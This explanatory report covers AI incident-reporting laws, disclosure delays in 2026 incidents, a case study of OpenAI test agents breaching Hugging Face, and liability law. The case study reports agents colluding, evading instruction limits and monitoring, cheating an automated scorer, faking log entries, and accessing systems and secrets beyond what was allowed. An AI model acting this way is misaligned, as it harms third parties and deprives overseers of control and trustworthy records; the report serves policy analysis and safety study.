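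| What | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days | 72 hours |
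| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by national law; 3% or €15 million where the AI Office is in charge | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers the death of even one person, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It applies whether the AI system led to the harm directly or indirectly.

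The reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, was due to start in August 2026. In July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It left the reporting article in place, but that article appears to cover no systems until those rules take effect. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

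Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the European Commission's code does. A company that follows the code reports serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. The first report can leave out the cause. The company sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it still have to show that they comply with the Act.

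California sets a much higher threshold. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means that a single incident of a listed kind, such as an autonomous cyberattack, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property;
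- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the $1 million fine, which is about 0.2% of revenue for a company just over that threshold. The maximum fine under the European rules is 3% of revenue or more.

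The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories and the same 24-hour rule. Its 72-hour period begins when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has, whichever comes first. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the fines were originally going to be ten times higher. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points to a conflict with the Trump administration, which wants one federal law instead of separate rules in each state.

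In both states the reports are exempt from public records laws. The Californian office can pass them to the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) reports that even those versions may omit what companies call trade secrets. The public will get an annual summary without names, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the consequences of a report are unclear.

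These laws require developers to inform an authority, not the victims. Victims may have a right to be told under other laws. The EU's data protection law, for example, requires the organisation responsible for personal data to tell people directly if a leak of their data is likely to put them at high risk. So if an AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers, the clinic has to warn its patients, but it can't until it notices the intrusion or the agent's developer tells it.

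### How long disclosure took in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, the public did not learn what an AI system had done until months later. The first three cases in the table come from *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). The last comes from Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and Anthropic's own report on unintended actions by its models.

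| Incident | Happened | Became public | Delay | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days | The prime minister announced it |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during a test | May | 18 September | 110 to 140 days | Google confirmed it after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal |
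| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | No date in the timeline | 30 July | Unknown | Anthropic found the cases in a review of more than 141,000 test runs and published them |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police | July | 9 October | 70 to 100 days | Anthropic reported it after a wider investigation |

The delays run from the event to publication, so they may overstate how long the victims waited to be told. Anthropic, for example, said it had contacted the three organisations. But Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the intrusion, and in another case the Philadelphia police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

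The laws in the previous table probably would not have shortened these delays much. As far as the public knows, none of the incidents injured anyone or did a billion dollars of damage. The only remaining category in California's definition covers a model that deceives its own developer, and breaking into someone else's server is not necessarily deception of that kind. The European code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits the intrusions better, but reports to the AI Office don't have to be made public.

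The legal deadlines also start late. The total delay has several parts:

delay = time until the developer notices + time until it decides to report + time until the victims learn of it

California's 15-day deadline starts when the incident is discovered, and the code's deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. If a developer takes 90 days to notice an intrusion and eight more to disclose it, a 15-day deadline does not make the disclosure any earlier. The review of 141,000 runs probably helped the victims more than a stricter deadline would have, because it found three intrusions in records that Anthropic already had.

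### How delay adds to the damage

Suppose an agent has exposed the passwords of 10,000 customers, and that each working password has a 2% chance per day of being used by a thief. The expected share of accounts abused after t days is

1 − 0.98^t

If customers learn of the leak after two days and change their passwords immediately, thieves will have used about 400 accounts. The number rises to about 2,600 if customers learn after 15 days, and to about 8,600 after 98 days, the delay in the Medicare case. Notification works here because the harm happens gradually and the victims can stop it. If the thieves used most of the passwords on the first day, a warning on the second day would prevent little of the harm.

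The real incidents were milder than this. The Medicare portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had reached no personal information. The tip to the Philadelphia police was marked as spam. In cases like these, delay harms the direct victims less than it harms other organisations that have the same weakness and don't know to look for it.

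A prompt warning in May, when Google's model broke into three companies during testing, might have led other developers to check their own tests sooner. Irregular, a security company, was running those tests and also the one in which a Meta model got onto the internet by itself and hacked another company. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, and a spokesperson for Irregular said it involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Ortutay does not date the Anthropic and Meta intrusions, so it is unclear whether a warning could have prevented them, which also depends on when Google noticed its own.

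Developers sometimes have good reasons to wait before telling the public about an incident. Announcing an unrepaired flaw shows attackers what to exploit, and an announcement based on the first day's evidence may be wrong. These reasons rarely justify a delay in telling the victims and the authorities. A developer can tell the affected organisation privately on the first day, give it time to repair the flaw, and publish the details afterwards.

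### Whether reporting duties discourage looking

The main objection to compulsory reporting is that it punishes companies for finding problems. A company can only report incidents it knows about, so its safest policy may be not to look for them. The developer that searches most thoroughly will have the most incidents to report and may appear the most dangerous.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A developer is considering an audit of its agents' old logs, which would cost $200,000 and have a 10% chance of uncovering a serious incident. If the audit finds one, the developer can correct a fault that would otherwise cost it $5 million later, but reporting it will cost $4 million in fines, lawyers and lost customers. The audit is worth, in millions of dollars,

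−0.2 + 0.1 × (5 − 4) = −0.1

so the developer doesn't carry it out. The victims, whose losses do not appear in this calculation, never hear of the incident.

| Change to the rules | Calculation (millions of dollars) | Advantage of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 + 0.1 × (5 − 4) | −0.1 |
| Protection lowers the cost of reporting to 1 million | −0.2 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) | 0.2 |
| An incident that the developer has not looked for has a 30% chance of coming out anyway, at a cost of 10 million | −0.2 + 0.1 × (5 − 4) + 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 | 0.2 |

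A government can therefore encourage audits by making the consequences of honest reporting less severe or the consequences of ignorance more severe. Journalists, victims and employees raise the chance that an incident comes out anyway, as the inquiry to Google did. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the protection doesn't extend to outside evaluators. This is a considerable gap when companies like Irregular run the tests in which incidents occur.

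A law can also require companies to look for incidents. The European Commission's code commits the developers that follow it to reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to making it easy for users to report incidents. SB 53 does this less directly, by requiring large developers to include their procedure for identifying critical safety incidents in the frameworks that the state can enforce.

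Aviation has long worked to make honest reporting less risky for the people who do it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by asking pilots to report such events. Many of them distrusted an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

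NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports from pilots, controllers and others, removes identifying details, and publishes the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must by law notify the national accident investigators of any accident immediately. American aviation therefore requires reports of serious harm and protects people who report near misses and honest mistakes.

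AI laws include parts of this arrangement. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. California keeps reports confidential, which protects the company, but it offers no immunity from fines or lawsuits. Other developers will learn little from an annual summary of the reports. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer for penalties, so a company's lawyers will consider the legal risk of reporting before its safety benefits.

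Aviation incident reporting is an imperfect model for AI. Pilots have a strong personal interest in preventing crashes because they are on the plane, whereas an AI company may lose only money. Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI, because only a few companies could have written a report about a frontier model escaping from a test, while thousands of pilots could have written one about a missed altitude. Drawing on several industries seems wiser than copying one, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries for lessons on designing AI incident reporting in the United States.

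Still, the TWA case closely resembles the one involving Irregular, because in both a company knew of a danger and its competitors did not. Developers could share the technical details of a near miss within days, through a body that cannot fine them, without waiting for the investigation into who was at fault, which usually takes months. For incidents that have already harmed someone, a government could waive the fine for a prompt and complete report and impose a much larger one for concealment. The waiver need not affect compensation, so a company that reported a leak on the first day could avoid the fine and still owe money to the customers whose files it exposed.

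## One incident from start to finish: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts, and three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. The case therefore shows how prevention, harm reduction and post-incident mitigation worked in the same incident, and how gaps in one increased the need for the others.

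The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated, and about 700 of these joined the intrusion. They mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make answers they got by cheating look genuine. This was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

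The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that apparently related to this test or a similar one.

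| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity testing resumes |
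| 11 to 13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish full reports |

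### Prevention: testing with reduced safeguards

OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, calls this kind of testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. But the tests also lacked two safeguards that OpenAI's products have: standing instructions for the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they take place.

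After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop" by more than a hundredfold. The company's technical report calls these experiments preliminary. OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and "can drop" may describe the best result instead of the usual one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report, however, that the original instructions told agents to use only one specified flaw in the target program. The agents discussed this restriction at length and looked for ways around it, so a rule in the instructions was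 not enough by itself.

A hundredfold reduction for each agent is also not a hundredfold reduction in the chance of an intrusion. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that there were 20,000, each with an independent 1% chance of trying to break out. About 200 would try, and it is practically certain that at least one would. With a chance of 0.01% each, only about two would try, but the probability of at least one attempt is still

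1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

One agent can have a large effect if others follow it. During the busiest part of the intrusion, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board quickly joined in. The production setup would probably have made other agents less willing to join, so it might have kept the intrusion much smaller even if it hadn't prevented the intrusion entirely.

OpenAI could also have changed the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to take part in the unauthorised communication when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Leaving out the unsolved tasks might have removed much of the motive to cheat. But unsolved tasks are useful for discovering that a new model can do something its predecessors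 could not, and OpenAI could not be sure which tasks were impossible. A change with fewer drawbacks would be to let an agent report that it can't find a solution and stop. OpenAI is now training its models to do this. In earlier training, it had sometimes unintentionally rewarded them for getting round a broken task by tampering with their surroundings.

### Harm reduction: warnings before the intrusion

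Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats, accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove safeguards to measure the models' abilities. It argues that the company should then have strengthened its other controls, such as isolation and automatic stops. The expected-loss formula supports this. If reducing the safeguards makes a harmful event a hundred times as likely, the remaining measures have to cut the resulting loss by 99% to keep the expected loss the same.

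OpenAI did the reverse, testing some of its most capable models with fewer safeguards than its products had and less supervision than its programmers' coding agents. It already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and check its actions, and it used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests.

OpenAI had three warnings. In late May, one team saw both the agents' communication and their unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to the same kind of communication but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, another team found that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. It removed their access and repaired the flaw they had used, which closed one route but did not change what the agents were trying to do. The people leading the response did not realise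 that the agents were working together. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

The next alert came eleven and a half days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. Stopping the tests sooner after the alert would have protected many of these secrets, but protecting Hugging Face required earlier detection, because the agents had entered its systems eight days before the alert.

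OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about breaking into another company. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring for exactly this behaviour before it reviewed the old records, and behaviour is easier to detect when it is known in advance. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the alert of 27 June.

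The agents' records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts studied. The faked entries were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors use different records from the ones the researchers received, but neither account shows whether they do. If agents can alter the records a monitor relies on, it may miss the actions that are most important to catch.

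### Post-incident mitigation: one intrusion and two investigations

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, after the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. An AI-based program that sorts security alerts had linked several signs of the attack. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed the police without knowing who was responsible. On 16 July it told the public about the intrusion and advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

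Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attacker had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried using models hosted by other companies. Those models' safety filters, which are meant to prevent misuse, blocked this recovery work because it involved submitting real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

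OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, while investigating the new alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same intrusion. If OpenAI had deleted those files during the clean-up, it might have taken much longer to find the connection.

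OpenAI's failure to detect the agents earlier also delayed its warning to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had to protect itself against what looked like an outside attacker. A smaller company without its own detection system might have learned of the intrusion only when OpenAI told it.

Bailey (2026) argues in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that no state law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to report the incident. New York's law was not yet in force, and nobody is known to have been injured. California's rule on models that deceive their developers may come closer to applying than it seemed in July, because the outside researchers later found faked records. But the agents were apparently trying to fool the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff, and the rule also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

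### What OpenAI changed

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the work it knew of that used the research model's family and had locked the models' weights (parameters). Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the family that was still running. It moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This kind of quarantine is possible only while the developer controls every copy, and even then OpenAI needed more than a week to find them all.

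OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. It is unclear how much the intrusion contributed to these decisions, because OpenAI was also preparing for the abilities of its Astra model. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026).

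OpenAI now requires monitoring for every test and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running these models, though this varies considerably. The figure gives some idea of how much OpenAI saved by not monitoring the July tests.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the staff on duty then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the approach taken on 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. If OpenAI meets these targets, agents would have about an hour after detection, plus the time it takes to stop them. Any time before the monitors detect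 the activity would be additional. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

These measures did not end the problem, and OpenAI paused training again in September after further unauthorised actions by its models.

### Which figures rest on measurement

The findings about what the agents did are better supported than the findings about what other safeguards would have achieved. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings, but the outside researchers who published their own report did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its claims about them.

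| Finding | Where it comes from | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated and 700 joined the intrusion | Messages and about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues did the analysis, relying heavily on AI agents that sometimes made errors |
| No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks | OpenAI's earlier test results | The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit as intended |
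| The production setup can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold | OpenAI's experiments after the incident | Outside the scope of the independent review |
| A second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions | OpenAI's trial on a set of records from the incident | Outside the scope of the independent review |
| The new monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the intrusion | OpenAI's estimate after reviewing the incident | Outside the scope of the independent review |

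The hundredfold figure was measured in new tests, so it doesn't show what would have happened in July. Only the last two rows are claims about the incident itself, and they cover what the safeguards would have detected, not whether staff would have responded in time.

### A warning shot or an ordinary failure

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It believes the intrusion shows that highly capable agents can now get round technical controls, work together without permission and do dangerous things that nobody told them to do. Much in the records supports this reading. Hundreds of agents divided the work among themselves, and many joined although they recognised that the work was outside their task and unethical, while a few refused. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls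 alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, gives the strongest version of the opposite reading, that OpenAI turned off its own safeguards, failed to contain the test and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight. Klonick argues that describing the incident as the feat of an unstoppable machine makes the company's apology also serve as an advertisement and leads legislators to the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed a law that would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick argues that a shutdown requirement would not address the real problems, and prefers independent audits, mandatory incident reporting, liability for harm to others and security standards for internal tests.

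The full reports, published a month after Klonick wrote, support much of this argument. OpenAI could have stopped the tests in June but chose not to, so a legal requirement to have an off switch would have changed little. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise focuses on the missed warnings. Recorded Future adds that the agents mostly used familiar techniques and that most of their roughly 17,600 recovered actions were part of failed attempts. That many failed actions should have made the attack easier to notice than a careful one.

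OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, so it goes too far to say that somebody simply "left the door open". But after 5 July the company knew that its agents could find such flaws, and it resumed testing two days later without the monitors. Poor management explains why this intrusion happened and why it lasted so long. The same lapse would have done less damage with weaker models, and the agents' abilities are a reason to expect worse if management does not improve. OpenAI may have shaped its account to impress investors, but that does not make the account false.

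Hugging Face's account does not fully support either reading. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. Bailey goes further and argues for more capable American open-weight models. Such models would help in a case like this one, but attackers could use them too. Providers could meet part of the need by approving trusted security teams in advance, so that their filters don't block those teams in an emergency. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

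### The measure that would have changed most

A firm rule for stopping and restarting tests would probably have made the biggest difference. Under such a rule, a test stops after a serious alert that nobody can show to be false, and restarts only after someone has explained the agents' behaviour. OpenAI would not have needed new technology to follow this rule. The alert of 27 June had already led its staff to the unauthorised communication, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI would have lost some testing time by stopping then.

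The condition for restarting tests matters as much as stopping them. OpenAI paused its tests in early July but resumed them after repairing the flaw, and the agents found another within a day. A longer pause would have helped only if the responders had learned what the other team saw in May and understood that the agents were cooperating to get out.

The best alternative is Saxe's suggestion that OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from all outside networks, though he acknowledges that he doesn't know the details of its setup. This would have protected Hugging Face even if nobody had been watching the agents. But OpenAI already believed that the environment was isolated, and cutting every connection would have meant rebuilding systems that the tests shared with other research, while stopping the tests only required a decision.

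Keeping the tests stopped would almost certainly have prevented the intrusion of 11 July, since the agents responsible came from tests that began after the restart. It is much less certain that it would have prevented a similar intrusion in August or September, because that would depend on what OpenAI found during the stop and whether it fixed more than the latest flaw.

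## Liability when careful conduct does not remove the risk

Because of a test OpenAI was running, Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and work through thousands of recorded events. Liability law determines who pays for losses like these. It compensates people for harm that someone else caused, and it makes companies more careful because they know they may have to pay. In the earlier release example, others bore most of the damage, so the company had no reason to wait. It would have had a reason if it had to pay for all of the damage.

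A rule can encourage care without compensating victims, as a fine paid to the state may do. A public compensation fund pays victims, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone more careful.

In most cases of accidental harm, the victim must prove *negligence*, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays however careful it was. The difference matters for AI systems because they can cause harm even when their developers take reasonable care, and under negligence the victims bear those losses.

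### Negligence and the missing precaution

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. When the case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, reached a federal appeals court in 1947, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

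B < P × L

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so Hand thought the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Most precautions only reduce the probability of an accident, so the relevant P is the size of that reduction. For the customer-records agent, halving the risk was worth $500,000 a year. The company is therefore negligent if it goes without monitoring that would halve the risk for $300,000 a year, but not if that monitoring would cost $700,000.

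The calculation is much harder when P is unknown. If the chance of a harmful event could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, halving it is worth between $50,000 and $5 million a year. A court then has no good way to tell whether leaving out monitoring that costs $300,000 was sensible or extremely careless.

Even if everyone knows the probabilities and costs, victims bear some of the losses that a careful company causes. Suppose the company installs the monitoring and no other precaution is worth its cost. Each year, a 1% chance of a $50 million loss remains, for an expected loss of $500,000. The company has met the legal standard, so it owes the victims nothing if that loss occurs.

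A claimant has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken and show that it would probably have prevented the harm. This was easy in the barge case, because a man on board could have called for help. "Train the model better" is too vague to be a precaution. A claimant can name a more specific measure, such as a filter or different training data, but has trouble showing what it would have changed. Retraining a model with different data alters its behaviour in many ways at once, and its output is partly random.

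Suppose a monitor would have caught 40% of an agent's harmful actions. A victim of one such action can't show that the monitor would *probably* have prevented it, so the developer may escape liability even if the monitor was cheap and would have prevented a lot of harm overall. The victim would do better to argue that the developer should have had two such monitors. If they fail independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of harmful actions. But safeguards often fail in the same cases, so the victim would need evidence that these two don't.

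Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers are liable under American law only if they neglect well-established precautions. In his example, OpenAI does all the usual testing before it releases a model, and a criminal then gets around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

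An AI developer can be negligent even if it takes the same precautions as the rest of its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugs carried them at the time. But radios were cheap and sold in shops, and people harmed by an AI system may not be able to identify a similar precaution that the developer failed to take.

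Weil's better argument is that courts judge how carefully someone acted without asking whether the activity was worth the risk. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip justified the danger to other people. Similarly, a court will probably examine how a developer tested a model, but not whether the developer should have trained or released it. When nobody can show that a system is safe, waiting may be the only precaution that works, and negligence law gives a company little reason to consider waiting.

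Negligence works much better for ordinary lapses. In the Hugging Face case, a claimant could name two missing precautions without understanding anything about the model's parameters. OpenAI already had monitors that it didn't use on these tests, and its staff could have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June.

American courts generally don't let people recover damages for a stranger's negligence if they have lost only money. In 2019, California's supreme court applied this rule to local businesses that had lost customers when residents moved out because of the gas leak at Aliso Canyon. If an AI agent carelessly shut down a payment network for a day, thousands of shops could therefore lose sales without its developer owing them anything.

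### Design defects and unknown risks

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. If one bottle in a batch has a crack, the manufacturer is strictly liable for the harm it causes. When every copy of a model gives the same bad advice, no copy deviates from the design, so a claimant has to argue that the design itself is defective.

The usual American test for defective design comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and courts often follow them. Under the test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant again has to say what the manufacturer should have done differently, so this form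 of product liability is close to negligence.

California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The burden of proof matters for AI because whoever has to prove something about an unmeasured risk will probably lose. The rule resembles affirmative safety, but it applies after someone is hurt.

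American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother continue her product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design.

Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have known of the risk. In the European version of this defence, a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on sale was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is what science could discover, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to investigate.

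The law is less clear when people know that a risk exists but can't find it in a particular product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court in London considered patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first had no test to tell which bags it was in. The judge held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, and the patients won.

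By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model sometimes invents medical advice can't excuse a particular answer by saying nobody could have predicted it. The defence would remain only for new kinds of failure. Hundreds of agents secretly cooperating to leave a test might have counted as new in early 2026, but since OpenAI's reports came out, no large developer can easily call it unknowable. But other judges have criticised parts of the blood ruling, and courts may not extend it to AI.

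American courts are divided over whether companies are liable for dangers they could not have known about. New Jersey's supreme court refused in 1982 to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been unknowable, then largely limited that decision to asbestos two years later. The asbestos ruling appeals to defenders of strict liability because the company chose to sell the product and the victim knew even less about the danger. But a penalty for an unknowable risk can't make anyone take better precautions against it, except by making companies more cautious about new products in general.

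### Answering for how badly software fails

*Crashworthy Code* (2019), by the legal scholar Bryan Choi, proposes holding manufacturers liable for failing to limit the damage when their software goes wrong. In Choi's view, complex software will always contain errors, so holding manufacturers liable for every error would demand the impossible, while excusing errors as inevitable would leave victims without compensation.

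The idea comes from car law. In 1966 a federal appeals court held that manufacturers didn't have to design cars for collisions, because collisions are not part of a car's intended purpose. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another court disagreed. Erling Larsen had been injured when a head-on crash drove the steering mechanism of a Chevrolet Corvair into his head. General Motors had not caused the crash, but the court held that collisions were foreseeable and that the company had to take reasonable care to make them less harmful. Most courts later accepted this view.

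Choi draws two lessons for software that controls physical things, such as driverless cars and medical devices. Courts can base liability on mitigation as well as prevention. They can also examine whether one part of the software tolerates faults, without having to judge all of the code.

Suppose an AI system at a pharmacy starts multiplying some doses by ten after an update, and 150 patients receive a wrong dose before a pharmacist notices. A separate, simple program could have compared every dose with the published maximum and caught 96% of the errors, leaving about 6 patients harmed instead of 150. The victims only have to show that this check was missing and would probably have protected them, which is easy with a 96% catch rate. They don't need to find out why the model failed or how the developer could have trained it better.

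This avoids much of the difficulty with negligence, because people understand a dose limit or an automatic stop far better than they understand a model. In the Cruise accident, for example, the injured pedestrian's lawyer could accept that the first collision was unavoidable and still claim for the 20 feet of dragging that followed.

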